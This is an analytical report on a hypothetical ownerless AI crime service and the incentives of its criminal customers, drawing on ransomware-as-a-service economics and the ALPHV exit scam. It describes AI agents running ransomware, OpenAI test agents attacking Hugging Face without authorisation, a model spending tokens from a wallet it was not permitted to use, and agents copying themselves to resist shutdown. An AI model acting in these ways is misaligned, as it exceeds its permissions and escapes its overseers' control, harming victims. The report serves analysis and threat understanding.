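# Criminal customers of an autonomous AI service: their incentives to sustain, control or betray it

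## What would an ownerless AI crime service be, and does one exist?

An ownerless AI provider would be an AI system that sells hacking, fraud or extortion services to criminals, holds its own money and pays for its own computing, with no person or firm in control of it. No public report describes one in operation. The idea drew attention in 2026 because most of the necessary parts already exist separately. AI agents (AI models connected to tools so they can carry out long tasks on a computer) can break into networks. Software can hold and spend cryptocurrency, and criminals already rent much of what they need from one another.

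Such a provider would depend on its customers more directly than a gang does. Gang members can live on savings or find other work when business is slow, but a system that rents its computers must pay for them or stop running. Customers could keep it running by buying its services, or they could stop buying, copy it or report it to the police. It is unclear which of these they would have reason to do, and most of the evidence comes from criminal services that people run.

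### Four properties and four levels

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of an ownerless AI system. Its self-sovereign agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works with no person supervising in real time. Resource autonomy means it earns, holds and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its tactics and tools when conditions change. A crime service with all four would break into a network for a customer without supervision, take payment into a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys it alone holds, rent servers in several places, and change its methods after defenders learn to counter them.

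Qu and colleagues treat these properties as things an agent can acquire in stages.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks, on accounts and computing that a human sponsor supplies | The sponsor, by ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Hold and spend money, and earn at least what it costs to run | The company that hosts it, whatever its bank balance |
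| 3 | Set up new copies of itself and pass on its keys and memory | Takedowns that outpace the new copies |
| 4 | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single administrator acting alone |

A service reaches Level 2 if its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost. It reaches Level 3 if new copies start up faster than hosts and police remove them. The line of copies can then survive the loss of any one machine.

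A fully ownerless provider belongs at Level 4, the only level at which Qu and colleagues describe "launch-and-detach", where the agent carries on regardless of what its developer now intends. Customer payments already sustain an agent at Level 2, but that agent may well have an owner, and its hosting company can switch it off.

An ownerless system can still have a purpose that a developer gave it. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the top-level goal, such as survival or steady income, and that the agent varies only the means. So a crime service could come from a developer who asked for fraud or from one who asked only for income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for revenue may find that illegal work pays better than legal work.

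Ownership becomes less clear once the agent has copies, because the money can be divided in several ways. Each copy might keep its own wallet, which leaves the developer with neither control nor profit. All the copies might share a wallet with the developer, who could then limit them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy might keep a private wallet and pass part of any surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since developers have an incentive to build them. If they are right, the first "ownerless" service on a criminal market would probably have a person behind it taking a cut, and a buyer would struggle to tell.

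### The human business it would resemble

The closest existing model is ransomware-as-a-service. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim buys the key. One group, the operator, writes the software, runs the servers and often handles the payments. The operator's customers, called affiliates, break into companies and run the software there. When a victim pays, the operator and affiliate split the ransom, and the affiliate usually keeps the larger share.

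Many groups also steal the victim's data before encrypting it. The operator then runs a leak site, a public page that names victims who have not paid and publishes their files. This pressures even companies with good backups. According to *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, a report by the threat-intelligence firm ZeroFox, the Maze group pioneered this "double extortion" in late 2019, and at least 15 ransomware families were using it by the end of 2020. The service model spread more slowly; it first appeared in 2016 and made up most of the market in 2019.

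Affiliates mostly pay for skills they lack. ZeroFox describes the typical affiliate as competent in one or two stages of an attack and reliant on playbooks or help from the group for the rest. An AI provider could sell that help and also take over the operator's work of providing the software, running the leak site and negotiating with victims. An agent that did both jobs well would have little need for affiliates unless they brought something it could not get itself, such as inside access to a company or a way to turn cryptocurrency into cash.

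### The customer's choices

A criminal who has found such a provider useful can keep paying it, by subscription or with a share of the proceeds. He can switch to tools he controls, such as an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it). He can try to take over the service by copying its code and weights or by obtaining the keys to its wallet. Or he can inform on it to the police or anyone else who will reward him.

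A customer can make more than one of these choices. He might pay for a year, copy what he can, and inform after his own arrest. The choices also have different effects than they would with a human operator. An informer can give the police servers, wallets and code at most, rather than people to arrest as he could with a gang, and at Level 3 or above there may be further copies he doesn't know about.

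### AI attackers with people behind them

The case that looked most like the popular picture came in July 2026. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported on an attacker that the cloud-security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. According to Sysdig, an AI agent broke into a company through an old, already patched flaw, stole credentials, encrypted 1,342 configuration settings and left a ransom note, all "with no human at the keyboard".

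That phrase was accurate about who was at the keyboard, but a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and provided the servers, as Sysdig later confirmed to the trade press and ZeroFox recorded. The attack was also unworkable as a business, because the agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so a victim who paid would have got nothing back. The Bitcoin address in the note was a well-known example from Bitcoin's own documentation. Sysdig thought the model might have reproduced it from its training data, or the operator might have picked it on purpose.

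About three weeks later, the attackers returned to the same compromised system with new ransomware that fixed the mistake with the key. ZeroFox attributes the improvement to the operator learning between attacks. JADEPUFFER had considerable operational independence, but the published accounts give no sign that the agent had its own money, copied itself elsewhere or adapted without its operator.

Reports from the autumn also describe people using AI as a tool. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026), the security firm Sophos describes how the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware used agents to move through victims' networks and collect passwords. People carried out the initial break-in and released the ransomware themselves. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) covers more than 20 exposed control panels, probably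 criminal, from which people chose targets and directed AI agents. The latest report is third-hand. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, drawing on USA Today, mentions an FBI alert of 13 November about hackers who use an open-source AI framework called ARTEX to automate intrusions.

One design comes closer to self-support. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Symantec captured the full instructions of an agent built to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval while running on other people's hijacked AI models. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the agent's built-in search for more leaked keys suggests "a design meant to sustain itself". Symantec caught it with a decoy system that did not execute the attackers' tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous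 Attacks* notes, so the evidence shows more about what the agent was meant to do than how well it works. The agent also has human operators, and because it steals its computing, it does not need paying customers.

### What is on sale

ZeroFox searched criminal markets, using information gathered up to 7 August 2026. It found no packaged ransomware kit built around an AI agent and no "autonomous pentest agent" on any venue that it could reach. ("Pentest" is short for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses.) Criminals were instead buying jailbroken chatbots and stolen accounts with legitimate AI companies.

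The part about ransomware kits still holds, as far as later reports show, but the wider claim does not. Positive Technologies' *Sale of the SCORPION PLATFORM (SCORPION-AI), an AI-powered pentesting tool* (2026) records a dark-web advertisement from 25 May for a platform whose seller says it picks its own tools once the buyer has set a target. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes another platform, MONST3R-AI, which the security firm Bitsight found on a restricted forum. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings across 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

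Neither product is an ownerless provider. Both are software sold by a human vendor, who keeps the money. MONST3R-AI does not come with a model, and the buyer supplies stolen access keys, a spending limit and a list of targets.

The absence of anything more is some evidence that no such service exists, but not proof. ZeroFox cautions that capable groups keep their best tools private, so forums give a poor view of what exists. That warning is fair for AI-run ransomware in general, but it applies less to a service that depends on customers, because they have to be able to find it. A small service dealing through closed channels could still escape notice.

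### Unauthorised is not ownerless

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No one had told them to, and no criminals were involved. Many headlines called the agents "rogue", but Scientific American reported that experts disputed the word.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional accepts the word but notes that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* applies the definition in Qu and colleagues' paper to the incident and reaches the same verdict, because the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing. They did use machines that nobody had given them, including Hugging Face's servers, but somebody else was paying for every one. OpenAI began shutting the runs down on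 19 July.

An agent that acts without permission can still have an owner, because ownership depends on who can stop the agent and who pays for it. An ownerless agent might also do exactly what its maker wanted. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes a small case of an unauthorised act by an agent that had an owner. An OpenAI model in training needed to pay a network fee, had no funds, and spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had no value outside testing, and the model remained under OpenAI's control throughout.

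Some projects do aim to build ownerless AI services. Qu and colleagues list Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically selling joke cryptocurrencies. The Romanian outlet Digi24, in *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, summarises a November report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report discusses Conway, a platform whose developers claimed in February 2026 to have built an AI that could earn enough to keep itself running and reproduce. Hayum says agents' abilities were limited then and have grown considerably since. Neither source describes any of these systems selling criminal services.

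Sources disagree about how far off a working version is. ITWeb says the remaining gap is procurement, since payment systems for machines, rented computing and cryptocurrency wallets are all available now. Hyperdimensional regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable. Its author reports meeting people, some well-resourced, who intend to release such agents deliberately, and guesses that many agents will turn to crime because competition will push the price of ordinary online work down to subsistence level. Qu and colleagues were more cautious in April, when they saw no complete example and little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, partly because small errors accumulate over long tasks.

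That last objection has weakened. The July agents kept up a coordinated effort for days, and carried on for nearly a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Older results on self-copying are also dated. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 test tasks, found that five leading models of the day posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, though they managed many of the component steps. There has been much less progress on earning money. Each part of such a service can be bought, but no one has yet shown an agent that finds and keeps paying customers and covers its costs from what they pay.

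## How do criminals enforce bargains without courts, and would it work on an AI?

An AI provider can keep paying customers only if they expect to get what they pay for. A criminal cannot sue a provider who cheats him, and online he often does not know who the provider is. Cybercriminals still work together widely, although Lusthaus (2012) points out in *Trust in the world of cybercrime* that they have even less reason to trust each other than other criminals do, because anonymity makes it hard to judge a partner or retaliate against one.

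Some criminal markets did work badly. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) argues that the chat-room markets of the time, where people sold stolen identities and hacking tools, were "lemon markets", in which buyers cannot tell good wares from bad, so they offer little and honest sellers leave. Sellers who took the money and delivered nothing, known as rippers, in effect taxed every transaction. Criminals who formed gangs and alliances avoided that tax and earned more, leaving the open market to newcomers, the unskilled and the people who preyed on them. This is an economic argument about old markets, but it suggests that an ownerless AI, with no allies, would have to start among strangers in the open market.

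Lusthaus (2018), in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, interviewed former cybercriminals to find out how the more successful ones cooperate. He names four mechanisms (reputation, appearance, performance and enforcement) and adds that meeting offline matters more than one might expect. An AI provider could attempt all four, but it could not meet anyone in person.

### When honesty pays

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard economic account of how bargains hold without courts. It is about lawful firms, but its assumptions suit criminals well: no court enforces the contract, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and a customer's only sanction is to stop buying. Under these assumptions, a firm deals honestly if the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-off gain.

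With a chance of closure added, the condition is:

G ≤ πδs / (1 − δs)

G is the extra money the provider gets by cheating now, and π (pi) is its profit per period from honest dealing. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one dollar due next period. The chance that the business survives each period is s. Next period's profit is therefore worth πδs today, the profit after that is worth π(δs)², and so on. The right-hand side is the sum of this series.

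Suppose a provider earns $100,000 a month and the monthly discount factor δ is 0.99. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each month, its future honest profit is worth about $4.9 million. At 90% the figure falls to about $820,000, and at 50% to about $98,000. A provider holding $1 million of a customer's money would therefore lose by stealing it at the 99% survival rate, but gain at the other two. Police pressure can make a provider less honest even without arrests, because a business that expects to close soon has little future income to protect.

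Profit matters as much as survival. Klein and Leffler show that a firm selling at cost will always cheat if customers cannot check quality before they buy, since it has no profit to lose. Customers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". An AI provider that has only just reached Level 2 earns little more than its running costs, so the low prices that attract customers would also give them a reason not to trust it.

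Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears at once when a seller cheats, and that the seller cannot reopen under another name. Both assumptions are doubtful in a criminal market. Much of what criminals do to keep each other honest is meant to make these assumptions true, or to put something other than future profit at risk.

| Means | What a human cheat can lose | What an ownerless AI can lose |
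|---|---|---|
| Repeat business | Future income | Future income, and then the computing it pays for |
| Reputation under a lasting name | Years of accumulated trust | The same, if a new name has to start from nothing |
| Vouching | The support of the member who recommended him | The same, unless its own copies did the recommending |
| Deposit | The money | The money |
| Escrow | Payment for the job | Payment for the job |
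| Forum arbitration and bans | Escrowed money and access to buyers | Escrowed money; access only if a new name is costly |
| Shared secrets | Freedom | Any servers or accounts that the customer can identify |
| Exposure of identity | Freedom, and safety from enemies | Nothing, though a hidden developer could be at risk |
| Violence | Health or life, and sometimes family | Nothing |

### A name worth keeping

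*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how an attacker's reputation can determine whether a ransom bargain holds. A customer who has paid in advance is in much the same position as the victim in this model. Once the victim has paid, releasing the files costs the attacker slightly more than deleting them, so an attacker with no reputation to protect deletes them. The victim foresees this and does not pay. If the attacker's reputation gains enough from keeping the bargain and suffers enough from breaking it, the attacker releases the files. The victim will then pay if they can afford the ransom and value the files more highly.

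It is hard to decide what an AI provider's name belongs to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents in lawful business. An AI has no body and can copy itself, split or vanish, so a penalty aimed at one agent may fall on another and leave the first undeterred. The paper concludes that incentives work only on a lasting unit with stable goals.

Their remedy is a registered company, owned by people and run by AIs, that acts only through a secure digital certificate. The certificate controls the company's money and computing, so the AIs in charge have good reason to guard it and to share it only with AIs that have the same goals. A criminal market could imitate part of this. An agent could sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key, and customers would attach its record to that key, whichever copy was using it, so a copy without the key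 would have no reputation.

The market lacks the registry, so one agent could hold ten keys, build a good record under each, and give one up whenever it had the chance to steal enough. People do this too, but maintaining each false identity takes time and attention. An agent could run copies of itself side by side, and the copies could buy from one another and leave good reviews.

Vouching has a similar weakness. When an established member recommends a newcomer, he stakes his reputation on the newcomer's conduct, and this works because he knows something about the person. He can know how an agent has behaved so far, but a Level 4 agent can install changes to its own strategies, and anyone who steals the key inherits the recommendation. Customers might reasonably trust a human voucher who had used the service for a year, but they would have less reason to trust ten enthusiastic strangers.

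Spending that cannot be recovered would be better evidence. Klein and Leffler explain expensive shop fittings and advertising as collateral for good behaviour, because the firm loses that money if it loses its customers. They treat short-term rental as the opposite case, because a firm can walk away from it. An agent that rents its servers by the month has almost no unrecoverable spending in the business, so it would have to create some collateral deliberately.

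### Money in someone else's hands

A deposit does that, because the provider leaves money with a third party, who pays it to the customer if the provider cheats. The deposit adds to the right-hand side of the condition. In the earlier example, a provider with a 90% chance of surviving each month would need to deposit about $180,000 before stealing $1 million stopped being worthwhile. With a 50% chance, it would need about $900,000. An agent that barely covers its costs would struggle to find either sum, so deposits would suit an established AI provider better than a new one.

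Escrow needs less capital. The customer pays a third party, who releases the money to the provider once the customer confirms that he has received the work. Neither arrangement requires the provider to have a body or a legal name, only to be worse off without the money. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will be true of AI agents generally, because an agent needs money and computing to pursue any goal. Nobody has tested this theoretical argument on a criminal market, but it assumes very little about the agent.

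The third party has to be honest, but he too will keep the money when it exceeds the value of his future business. If police close his forum, the provider may lose its deposit even if it behaved well, so the deposit deters less as a seizure becomes more likely.

Software can sometimes replace the human escrow holder. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Vakilinia and colleagues for a blockchain program that exchanges a ransom for a decryption key in a single step, so that neither side can take one without giving up the other. This works because the ransom and the key are both digital and a program can check them. A program cannot so easily check whether a provider has kept a copy of what it learned about a customer. Ordinary escrow does not protect against that either, because the third party releases the money long before any betrayal. Technical proofs of good conduct might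 partly solve this problem.

### Secrets, exposure and violence

Criminals can also make each other trustworthy by sharing secrets that would ruin them if revealed. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in 1960 with the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to a crime of his own or commit one in front of the kidnapper. Each man could then expose the other, so both would keep quiet. The sociologist Diego Gambetta took up the theme in *Codes of the Underworld*. According to the description by its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book includes disclosing one's own crimes among the messages that criminals send deliberately.

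Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna. Pairs of students decided whether to enter a joint venture. Staying out paid each of them €4.50. If both entered, one of them, chosen at random, controlled the proceeds and could either share them, which paid each student €6.50, or run off with them, which paid €8.50 and cost the partner €1. The researchers labelled the 94 students who chose to run off three or more times in the first part of the experiment "hawks".

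In some later rounds, a hawk could reveal the label before playing, and the partner could then impose a €4 penalty at a cost of €0.50. Running off gained a student only €2, so the penalty turned it into a loss. Two hawks who had revealed themselves could also each choose to punish only if the other did, which created a small version of mutually assured destruction. Gambetta and Przepiorka found that students understood the advantage of exposing themselves and used it to cooperate. However, the stakes were small, and a penalty followed whenever the partner asked for one, whereas police act less reliably on tips.

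Gambetta and Przepiorka identify two conditions for such secrets to work: someone must be likely to punish the offender once informed, and must be unlikely to find out without being told. An ownerless AI fails the first condition in most respects. It would not risk prison by confessing to crimes, so its confessions would not bind it to a bargain. The customer's secrets could still be used against them, and the AI would learn many of these secrets in the course of its work. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that people accept such one-sided exposure only for high rewards, as when a recruit commits a crime to join a gang.

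The one important secret a customer might hold is where the agent runs. Threatening to reveal it is a serious threat to a Level 2 agent, which depends on its hosting company, but a weak one to a Level 3 agent with other copies. The second condition also applies here, because the customer can no longer use a server's location as a threat once the police have found it.

Doxxing, or exposing someone's identity, requires a person to expose. Mikhail Matveev, one of the people behind the RAMP forum, used the aliases Orange, Wazawaka and BorisElcin, and Russian authorities arrested him in 2024. An AI agent's aliases have nobody behind them unless a developer still takes a share of the income. A customer who suspected that a developer did would have a reason to look for them, since the service would be easier to trust if someone behind it had something to lose.

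Criminal groups use violence to punish cheats. An article in a periodical of the RCMP, Canada's national police force, explains that they also use it as a form of hostage-taking, because a group holds compromising information on any member who has committed violence for it. Kinship can serve the same purpose. None of this works on software, but it doesn't work on anonymous human providers either. A ransomware affiliate who knows his operator only by a screen name cannot hurt him or find his family. An AI service is therefore best compared with an anonymous stranger online, whom customers already trust mainly because of his reputation and the money he has at stake.

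### What forums did, and where the deals went

Online forums combined several of these means. They gave traders lasting names, held money in escrow and spread the news when someone cheated. In a dispute, an administrator could decide who was owed the money and ban the loser. RAMP, a Russian-language forum, was the best-known such forum for ransomware after two larger rivals, XSS and Exploit, banned the subject. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Takes Down RAMP Ransomware Forum*, Tammy Harper of the security firm Flare says RAMP was widely regarded as "a high-trust escrow environment". Rebecca Taylor of Sophos says its administrator, known as Stallman, was central to maintaining trust and enforcing the rules.

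According to Computer Weekly's *RAMP ransomware forum goes dark in probable FBI sting*, RAMP members had to pay fees and meet a minimum level of activity, and the forum still had several thousand members at its height. These requirements make bans more effective, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to meet them again. The fee would deter an AI agent more than the activity requirement, since an agent could keep spare accounts active with little effort but would have to pay for each one. A forum that wanted its bans to work on AI providers would therefore have to charge a high entry fee or demand a large deposit, and either would also keep out poorer human sellers.

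The judges had interests of their own. Stallman, who enforced the rules, also traded in the market. After the seizure he announced, in a post quoted in ITPro's *The FBI has seized the RAMP hacking forum*, that he would keep buying access to hacked networks and that his core business had not changed. Yelisey Bohuslavskiy of the intelligence firm RedSense claims that people close to the Russian security services created RAMP so that new ransomware groups would reveal themselves. That is one analyst's account, but the general worry about infiltration is common. A review of Lusthaus's book *Industry of Anonymity* on an LSE blog mentions the risk that an anonymous partner is an undercover officer.

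Police closed much of this system within a year. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, which draws on ZeroFox's research, reports that XSS was seized in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026. A third forum, LeakBase, went down in March 2026. Not all the closures were final, since a forum named XSS was running six months after the seizure, when Stallman announced the loss of RAMP there. He said he would not build a replacement and invited sellers to reach him through private messages and the chat services Jabber and Tox.

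Brokers who sell access to hacked company networks very likely also moved to private channels, most often Tox, according to ZeroFox's researchers. Their public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026, but the researchers think crime very likely did not fall. Extortion gangs claimed about 573 victims a month in 2025 and about 718 a month through October 2026, though gangs exaggerate. The listing figures stop too early to show much of the effect of losing RAMP.

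Prices have diverged too. Basic access averaged about $1,427 in early 2023 and sold for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, while administrator credentials for a whole company network averaged about $8,000. The expensive trade now depends on private relationships. This looks much like the two tiers that *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* described in 2009, and an AI provider with no relationships would start in the lower tier.

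Private dealing also weakens the condition for honesty. On a forum, a provider that cheats one customer risks losing all of them. In private chats it may lose only the one it cheated, so π shrinks to the profit from that customer. If the provider that earns $100,000 a month and has a 99% chance of surviving each month has 50 equally profitable customers who never speak to one another, what it stands to lose by cheating one of them falls from about $4.9 million to about $98,500. Customers do gossip, so the true figure would lie between the two. But the seizures removed the places where gossip reached everyone, and an agent without a body or a legal name depends on that kind of enforcement more than a person does.

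### An agent that does not retire

An AI provider could plausibly be more honest than a human one. Klein and Leffler show that trust collapses if everybody knows when a firm will make its last sale. The firm will cheat in the last period, so customers refuse to buy then, which makes the period before it the last one, and so on back to the start. Trust can survive if the end date is uncertain. But human operators do stop, and they know their plans before their customers do. An operator who has decided to retire can take the money and leave, as the ransomware group ALPHV did to an affiliate in 2024. An AI agent doesn't reach an age when it would rather stop working and live on its savings. It needs income every month to keep running, and it may value future income almost as much as present income.

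Patience matters less than the chance of survival. If the provider in the example has a 50% chance of surviving each month, increasing δ from 0.99 to 1 raises the value of its future only from about $98,000 to $100,000. An agent that hosts and police were likely to remove soon would therefore have little reason to protect its reputation, however long it might have run if left alone.

The need for income can also give an agent a reason to steal, because stolen money pays for computing just as earned money does. An agent with costs of $20,000 a month could run for 50 months on a theft of $1 million. An agent that could not pay its next bill would have the strongest reason to steal, since staying honest would mean shutting down within the month.

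The argument is strongest for a Level 3 agent that trades under a single key. No arrest would end the business, and the name could outlive any one machine, so s might be higher than for a human gang. But the ability to make copies also makes a spare name easy to set up. Whether such an agent would be more honest than a person depends on which effect is larger, and there is no evidence on that yet. Cautious customers would probably pay in small, frequent amounts and insist on escrow for anything larger. Those terms would suit subscriptions to a hacking tool better than ransomware, where a single payment can be worth years of the provider's honest profit.

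## What do customers do when a provider steals their money?

In March 2024 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, shut down after an affiliate accused it of keeping all of a $22 million ransom. Other criminal businesses had ended in exit scams, closing while they still owed their customers money. ALPHV's closure left enough evidence to estimate how much the operators gained by cheating and to follow what their customers did next.

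ALPHV began recruiting in December 2021. Its advert, translated by the security firm Group-IB, offered affiliates 80% of ransoms up to $1.5 million, 85% of those up to $3 million and 90% of larger ones. In a later criminal case that fits this scale, three Americans agreed to give ALPHV's administrators 20% of what they collected and shared the other 80% of a ransom of about $1.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

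The advert also promised security against outsiders who might trace the money or break into the servers. But an affiliate whose ransom went to ALPHV first still had to trust the operators to pass on his share.

### From the raid to the closure

On 19 December 2023, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had got inside ALPHV's network and seized several of its websites. The FBI had also built a decryption tool and offered it to more than 500 victims, who could then restore their files without paying. The department estimated that victims had avoided about $68 million in ransom demands, and later raised its estimate of the savings to about $99 million. Affiliates would have received most of any money from those attacks, so the operators' poor security had already cost their customers a good deal.

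ALPHV briefly regained control of its site. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the group lifted its limits on targets and promised 90% commissions to affiliates who stayed. The higher commission made ALPHV less trustworthy, because it cut the operators' share of an ordinary ransom from 20% to 10% and so left them less future profit to lose by cheating.

Enough affiliates stayed to keep the business going. The February 2024 update of *#StopRansomware* (FBI, CISA and HHS, 2023) reports nearly 70 victims on the leak site since mid-December. The group had largely recovered by late January, according to Corvus Insurance's *Q1 Ransomware Report*.

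On 21 February, an attack crippled Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles nearly 40% of American medical claims. On 1 March, a cryptocurrency address that researchers had already linked to ALPHV received about $22 million. Two days later, an affiliate calling himself "notchy" complained on the RAMP forum that ALPHV had taken the ransom and suspended his account. He said the administrators kept "lying and delaying" when he contacted them (Krebs on Security, 2024). UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later confirmed the payment at a Senate hearing (The Record, *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*).

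By 5 March, ALPHV's site showed an FBI seizure notice, and a representative had announced on RAMP that the group was closing because of "the feds". The notice appeared to be a copy of the one from December. Dissent (2024) reports in *Updating*, a post on DataBreaches, that Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft found differences in the page's code and asked British law enforcement, who denied any part in a new seizure.

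The representative also claimed that the group had been trying to push the affiliate's payment through with a higher transaction fee. That might explain a delay of a few days, but it does not explain the copied notice. RAMP had little power over him by then. It could have banned him, but he had already told the forum that it could delete his account.

### What the theft was worth

In the condition for honest dealing, ALPHV's gain from cheating is notchy's share of the ransom. The operators' future profit is harder to estimate, but FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) gives a starting point. ALPHV's affiliates had received nearly $300 million by September 2023, about 22 months after the group started, an average of roughly $13.6 million a month.

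If affiliates kept 80% of everything, the operators normally earned about $2.7 million a month and gained $17.6 million by cheating notchy. Cheating was therefore more profitable if they expected less than about six and a half more months of business. However, the advertised terms gave the affiliate 90% of a ransom this large, which raises the gain to $19.8 million. If the operators had to give every affiliate 90% from then on, as they had promised after the raid, their future income would also be smaller.

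| Affiliates' share | Gain from cheating | Operators' normal monthly income | Months of income equal to the gain | Cheating pays if the monthly chance of survival is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of every ransom | $17.6 million | $2.7 million | 6.5 | 87% |
| 80% of ordinary ransoms, 90% of this one | $19.8 million | $2.7 million | 7.3 | 89% |
| 90% of every ransom | $19.8 million | $1.4 million | 14.5 | 95% |

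The last column uses the monthly discount factor of 0.99 from the earlier example. All three rows assume that income arrived evenly, that the operators had no running costs, that business after the raid was as good as before, and that closing ended their income for good.

Most of these assumptions make cheating look less attractive than it was. Running costs and lost business would both reduce the profit from staying honest, and ALPHV seems to have lost some business. Group-IB counts 427 victims on ALPHV's leak site in 2023, or about 36 a month, compared with fewer than 30 a month after the raid. Leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay, so these counts are only a rough guide to income. But if income fell by a fifth, the 14.5 months in the bottom row would rise to about 18.

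The operators may also have kept more than notchy's share. Krebs on Security (2024) wrote in October that they left with all the money they still owed to affiliates. But a source who had been involved with ALPHV told Dissent he had heard that other affiliates' problems "got resolved" in the last day or so. If Krebs is right, the operators gained more than the table shows.

Nobody outside the group knows how long the operators expected their service to last. They had reason to be pessimistic, because the FBI had already been inside their network, and police had seized the servers of their largest rival, LockBit, ten days before the ransom arrived. A 5% monthly risk of closure would not have seemed high to them.

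The size of the ransom mattered just as much. The average ransom in the first quarter of 2024 was $381,980, according to Coveware's *RaaS devs hurt their credibility by cheating affiliates in Q1 2024* (2024). Keeping an affiliate's share of an average ransom would have gained ALPHV three to eight days' normal income, which hardly justified damaging its reputation. The Change Healthcare ransom, at $22 million, was nearly 58 times the average. An affiliate could have received honest payments from ALPHV for two years and learned very little about what it would do with that much money. Customers of an AI provider with a long record of small jobs would likewise know very little about how it would handle a large sum.

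### What the affiliate still had

Notchy had lost his share, but he said he still had four terabytes of data from Change Healthcare. He could sell it, threaten to publish it or demand a second ransom. These options would hurt Change Healthcare but would not recover the money from ALPHV.

On 8 April, a newer ransomware group called RansomHub listed Change Healthcare on its leak site. It wrote that ALPHV had stolen the ransom, but that "we have the data and not ALPHV". *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* reports that a week later the group published some patient records and internal documents as proof, then replaced that message with a notice that the data was for sale. RansomHub also invited individual insurance companies to pay to have their data removed from the sale.

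It is unclear how RansomHub got the data. The group claimed to be associated with the cheated affiliate, according to a Wired report cited by BenefitsPRO (2024). Recorded Future (2024) describes two theories circulating among researchers. RansomHub might have been a separate group that ALPHV's former affiliates were joining, or it might have been ALPHV under a new name, trying to collect from the same victim twice.

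RansomHub later removed the listing, according to teiss' *UnitedHealth admits to paying a ransom*. Criminals sometimes remove listings after a payment or a sale, but there is no public proof of either here. UnitedHealth has confirmed only the $22 million payment. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*, a member of Congress asked Witty whether he could say that the hackers had kept no copies, and he replied, "I cannot affirmatively say that. No."

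Holding the data gave the affiliate a second chance at payment. It had not stopped ALPHV from cheating him, because the operators were leaving and no longer needed the victim's trust. Keeping the data may also have hurt other criminals. Coveware reported that 28% of victims paid in the first quarter of 2024, a record low, and argued that whenever stolen data resurfaces after a payment, future victims have another reason to refuse. Better backups were also reducing payments, so the Change Healthcare case explains at most part of the fall.

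A customer of an AI provider could be worse off than notchy. If the agent broke into the company, copied the files and stored them on servers it rented, the customer would have nothing to sell once the agent stopped answering him. He would be safer if he kept control of part of the work, such as the stolen data or the contact with the victim.

### Where the affiliates went

Coveware expected the hundreds of affiliates affected by the troubles at ALPHV and LockBit to do one of three things. Some would give up crime, because the work had become riskier and they might not get paid. Others would work without an operator and keep attacking companies with leaked builders (programs that produce ready-to-use ransomware), including those of the groups Conti and Babuk. The rest would find another ransomware service and hope for better treatment.

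Coveware's figures for that quarter show some movement in the last two directions. Akira, already the leading group, had 21% of the cases. Black Basta entered the rankings with 9%, while Phobos, a cheap service that suits attackers who want to work more independently, rose to 6%. ALPHV also had 6%, one place lower than in the previous quarter. Coveware had no comparable count of people who quit, because someone who stops attacking companies produces no cases.

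SC Media reported that smaller groups began recruiting the stranded affiliates on the dark web. ReliaQuest thought it likely that several ALPHV members had moved to other operations, including RansomHub. These providers benefited from ALPHV's bad reputation, but they also had to show affiliates that they would not steal from them as ALPHV had.

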